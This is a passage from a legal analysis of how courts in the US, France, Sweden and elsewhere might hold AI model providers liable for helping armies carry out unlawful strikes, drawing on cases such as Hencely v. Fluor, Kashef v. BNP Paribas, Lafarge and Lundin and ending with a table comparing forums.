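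The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this broader protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* in April 2026. The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan by a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. When Winston Hencely, an American soldier, confronted him, the bomber blew himself up, killing five people and fracturing Hencely's skull. The Army found that Fluor had let the bomber take tools he did not need for his job and had failed to escort him around the base as the rules required. The justices held, six to three, that federal law did not block Hencely's negligence claim, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did.

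D's protection therefore depends on what the army told it to do. *Boyle* does not usually cover a standard product, so it would help D little if D sold the army the same model it sells to everyone. If the army instead specified that the model must leave children out of its summaries, and D warned the army of the danger, D would have a much better defence to a civil claim over that feature. This is awkward because making the same change could be strong evidence of purpose in a criminal court.

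*Hencely* may also help the widow less than it helped Hencely. He could show that Fluor was careless without asking a judge to criticise a military decision, whereas she has to show that a strike the army itself chose to carry out was unlawful. D would argue that her claim interferes with military judgement in a way that his did not. She could answer that D itself chose to keep helping after 1 June, but a court would still have to decide whether the strike was lawful. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) explains, courts must now examine a contractor's particular conduct, so the outcome is hard to predict.

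A claim in an American court may fail even when the military customer is foreign. Relatives of Rachel Corrie, an American activist killed by an Israeli military bulldozer, and of Palestinians killed or injured in home demolitions sued Caterpillar, which made the bulldozers. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their case in 2007 because the United States had paid for the machines, and the court could not rule against Caterpillar without questioning the decision to pay for them. A model provider whose foreign customer pays with American military aid could make the same argument.

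### A Swiss claim in New York

An American court may also apply another country's law. In October 2025, a New York jury found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for helping the government of Sudan abuse its people between 1997 and 2011. The bank had handled transactions for the government. Hon explains in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* (2026) that the plaintiffs first sued under state law, but the court applied Swiss law because the bank's Geneva branch had carried out the transactions.

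BNP Paribas tried to stop the case by arguing that American judges should not review another state's official acts. The appeal court in New York rejected this argument, holding that genocide cannot be an official act of state. According to Hausfeld's *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, an account by a law firm for the plaintiffs, the trial court later let the claim continue because the plaintiffs had alleged enough to show that the bank "knew or should have known" it was financing genocide. That standard can cover a bank that was only careless.

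The jury awarded three Sudanese refugees $20.75 million. Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) reports that in January the judge refused to set the verdict aside. The award covers only those three, although the wider class action includes more than 20,000 refugees.

The bank has appealed. In *Sudan Litigation* (2025, since updated), BNP Paribas argues that Swiss and European law allowed its transactions, which it says involved goods such as cotton, oil and grain and never weapons. It denies that they caused the plaintiffs' injuries and says the judge kept evidence of their lawfulness from the jury. In May 2026, the Swiss and American governments filed briefs supporting its appeal. In August, ECCHR (2026), a human rights group based in Berlin, joined other organisations in a brief supporting the refugees, which argues that Swiss law already treats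 financing international crimes as both unlawful and criminal. On 30 August, BNP Paribas (2026) said it would soon file its reply.

The Swiss government's support is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but it may not defeat their case. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges should give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it. If the verdict survives, it will show that a supplier's liability can depend on where its staff did the work, not that American law makes suppliers liable for their customers' crimes.

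That could matter a great deal to D, because if engineers in Zurich ran the service for the targeting unit, the widow could argue that Swiss law should decide her claim. She could point to fewer such connections for Supplier A, which shipped its servers from one warehouse on one day.

### Lafarge in France

French prosecutors can charge companies as well as people. Lafarge, a French cement company, opened a plant in northern Syria in 2010. According to the *Decision* (2021) of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, Lafarge's Syrian subsidiary moved its foreign managers to Egypt in 2012 but kept its Syrian employees at work. The subsidiary paid the armed groups that controlled the area, including the Islamic State, to keep the plant open. The Islamic State seized the plant in September 2014.

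Investigating judges charged Lafarge with complicity in crimes against humanity in 2018. A Paris appeal court cancelled the charge the next year because it thought Lafarge had paid an armed group to keep its plant running and had not intended to be associated with the group's crimes. In effect, the court applied something close to a purpose standard.

The Court of Cassation overturned that decision on 7 September 2021. According to ECCHR's *Historic victory before French Supreme Court on the indictment of multinational Lafarge* (2021), the court held that a company can be complicit if it knowingly pays millions of dollars to an organisation "whose sole purpose is criminal". A commercial motive is therefore no defence. D's head of sales, who wants only a contract renewal, would be at greater legal risk under this rule than under the ICC's purpose standard. But most armies do not have a solely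 criminal purpose, so a prosecutor would have to show that D knew it was assisting the unlawful strikes.

The complicity charge against Lafarge has not yet led to a trial. On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted the company of different offences, financing terrorism and violating sanctions. *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026) reports that the court also convicted eight individuals and found that Lafarge had paid terrorist groups about €5.5 million in 2013 and 2014. The court fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for financing terrorism, and sent Christian Herrault, who had overseen its Syrian operations, to prison for five years. AA's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026) reports that the company and eight co-defendants have appealed. According to *War and business*, the investigation into complicity in crimes against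 humanity was still open at the time of the verdict.

Lafarge had already pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and paid $778 million in fines and forfeiture, according to The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria*. That prosecution relied on laws against supporting listed terrorist groups, which rarely include national armies. American prosecutors could instead use the War Crimes Act of 1996 together with the general federal law on accomplices, but they are unlikely to charge a company for helping their own army. They first brought charges under the Act in 2023, against four men who had fought for Russia.

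French courts have a clear link to a French company like Lafarge, but they would need some other link, such as a French victim, to reach an American provider. In 2021, investigating judges in Paris charged Amesys, another French company, with complicity in torture over a surveillance system it had sold to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

### Lundin in Sweden

A Swedish case shows how long executives can remain at risk of prosecution. Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, the former chairman and chief executive of the company once called Lundin Oil, are on trial in Stockholm for complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. According to ThePrint, prosecutors say the company asked the Sudanese government to secure a possible oilfield, knowing that the army would have to seize the area by force. The army and its allies then bombed and killed civilians and burned villages. Both men deny the charges.

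Lundin allegedly asked for the military operations instead of selling the army something to carry them out, so this is not a typical supplier case. But like D, the company is accused of continuing its relationship with the army while the army committed crimes. The required state of mind is also easier to prove under Swedish law than under the ICC's statute, because intent in Sweden includes realising that a crime may follow and being indifferent to whether it does.

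Schneiter is Swiss and lives in Switzerland, but the Supreme Court of Sweden's *Swedish court has jurisdiction to hear a case of alleged war crimes* (2022) confirmed that a Swedish court could try him. An executive of a model provider could therefore face trial in a country where she has never lived, if her case is sufficiently connected to that country.

Prosecutors also want the company, now called Orrön Energy, to forfeit the benefit it gained. They put that benefit at about 2.38 billion kronor, according to the company's *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat* (2023). Orrön disputes both the claim and the calculation.

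The trial opened in September 2023, after more than a decade of investigation, and took over 300 days in court. The judges had planned to rule on 3 December 2026, but Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026) gives a new date of 17 February 2027, nearly 24 years after the last of the alleged crimes.

Prosecutors and victims also have other routes in Europe, such as the Dutch criminal courts, which convicted van Anraat and Kouwenhoven. In the complaints against Microsoft in Ireland and the Netherlands, data protection regulators would need to decide only whether the company handled personal data unlawfully, not whether it was complicit in a war crime.

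### Proof and secrecy

In any court, the widow would have to prove that the strike was unlawful, that D's model contributed to it, and that D had the required state of mind. Different parties usually hold the evidence for each. The army knows why it attacked, D and the army may both have records of the requests, and D has its own emails.

Hencely was fortunate that the Army investigated the bombing and blamed the contractor, because he could rely on its findings. An army accused of bombing a market has good reason not to publish its own investigation, and may classify it.

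In the United States, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Five men who said the CIA had secretly flown them abroad for torture sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a company that allegedly planned the flights. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit voted six to five to dismiss the case before trial because it thought continuing would create an unacceptable risk of exposing secrets. Jeppesen had allegedly supplied a service flight by flight, much as D supplies one answer at a time. If D's customer were an American targeting unit, the government could ask a judge to dismiss the widow's case on the same ground, even if D's own records supported her.

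Secrecy can harm the provider too. D might have blocked the request that picked out the market, and an officer might then have chosen the market from a classified drone video. D could not use the video to clear itself unless the government released it.

Companies' own documents can supply some of the missing evidence. In the Lafarge case, the complainants relied on minutes of weekly security meetings, together with United Nations reports and the Islamic State's own videos, to argue that the company knew about the group's crimes. Similar documents at D could show what its managers knew after 1 June, but not what an officer did with a particular answer. To show that, a prosecutor would still need the army's records, a witness from the unit or logs detailed enough to be matched to the strike.

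Supplier C's sealed copy makes this harder because only the army has the requests, as with Claude Gov. Supplier D's logs are better evidence. A claimant abroad can ask an American court to order a company in its district to hand over records for use in a foreign case, though the judge may refuse and the government may object on security grounds. If the investigation takes as long as the Lundin investigation, D could delete its logs on an ordinary schedule long before anyone asks for them.

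| Forum | Possible defendant | Mental standard | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | Individual officers and engineers | Purpose, or knowledge of a group's criminal intention | Limited jurisdiction, and getting the accused to The Hague |
| US federal courts, under the Alien Tort Statute or the torture statute | Nobody, for aiding unlawful strikes | None applies | *Cisco* rules out the claim |
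| US courts, under state law | Companies and individuals | Usually knowledge for aiding; carelessness for some other claims | Contractor protections, foreign policy and state secrets |
| US courts, under Swiss law | Companies and individuals | Knew or should have known, as applied to BNP Paribas | A sufficient link to Switzerland, and the pending appeal |
| US criminal courts | Companies and individuals | Intent to assist, with advance knowledge | Federal prosecutors must choose to bring the case |
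| French criminal courts | Companies and individuals | Knowledge | A link to France, and proof of help with the crimes themselves |
| Swedish criminal courts | Individuals; companies may forfeit gains | Intent, including indifference to a known risk | A link to Sweden, and years of investigation |
| Dutch criminal courts | Companies and individuals | Knowingly accepting a reasonable chance of the crime | A link to the Netherlands, and evidence held abroad |
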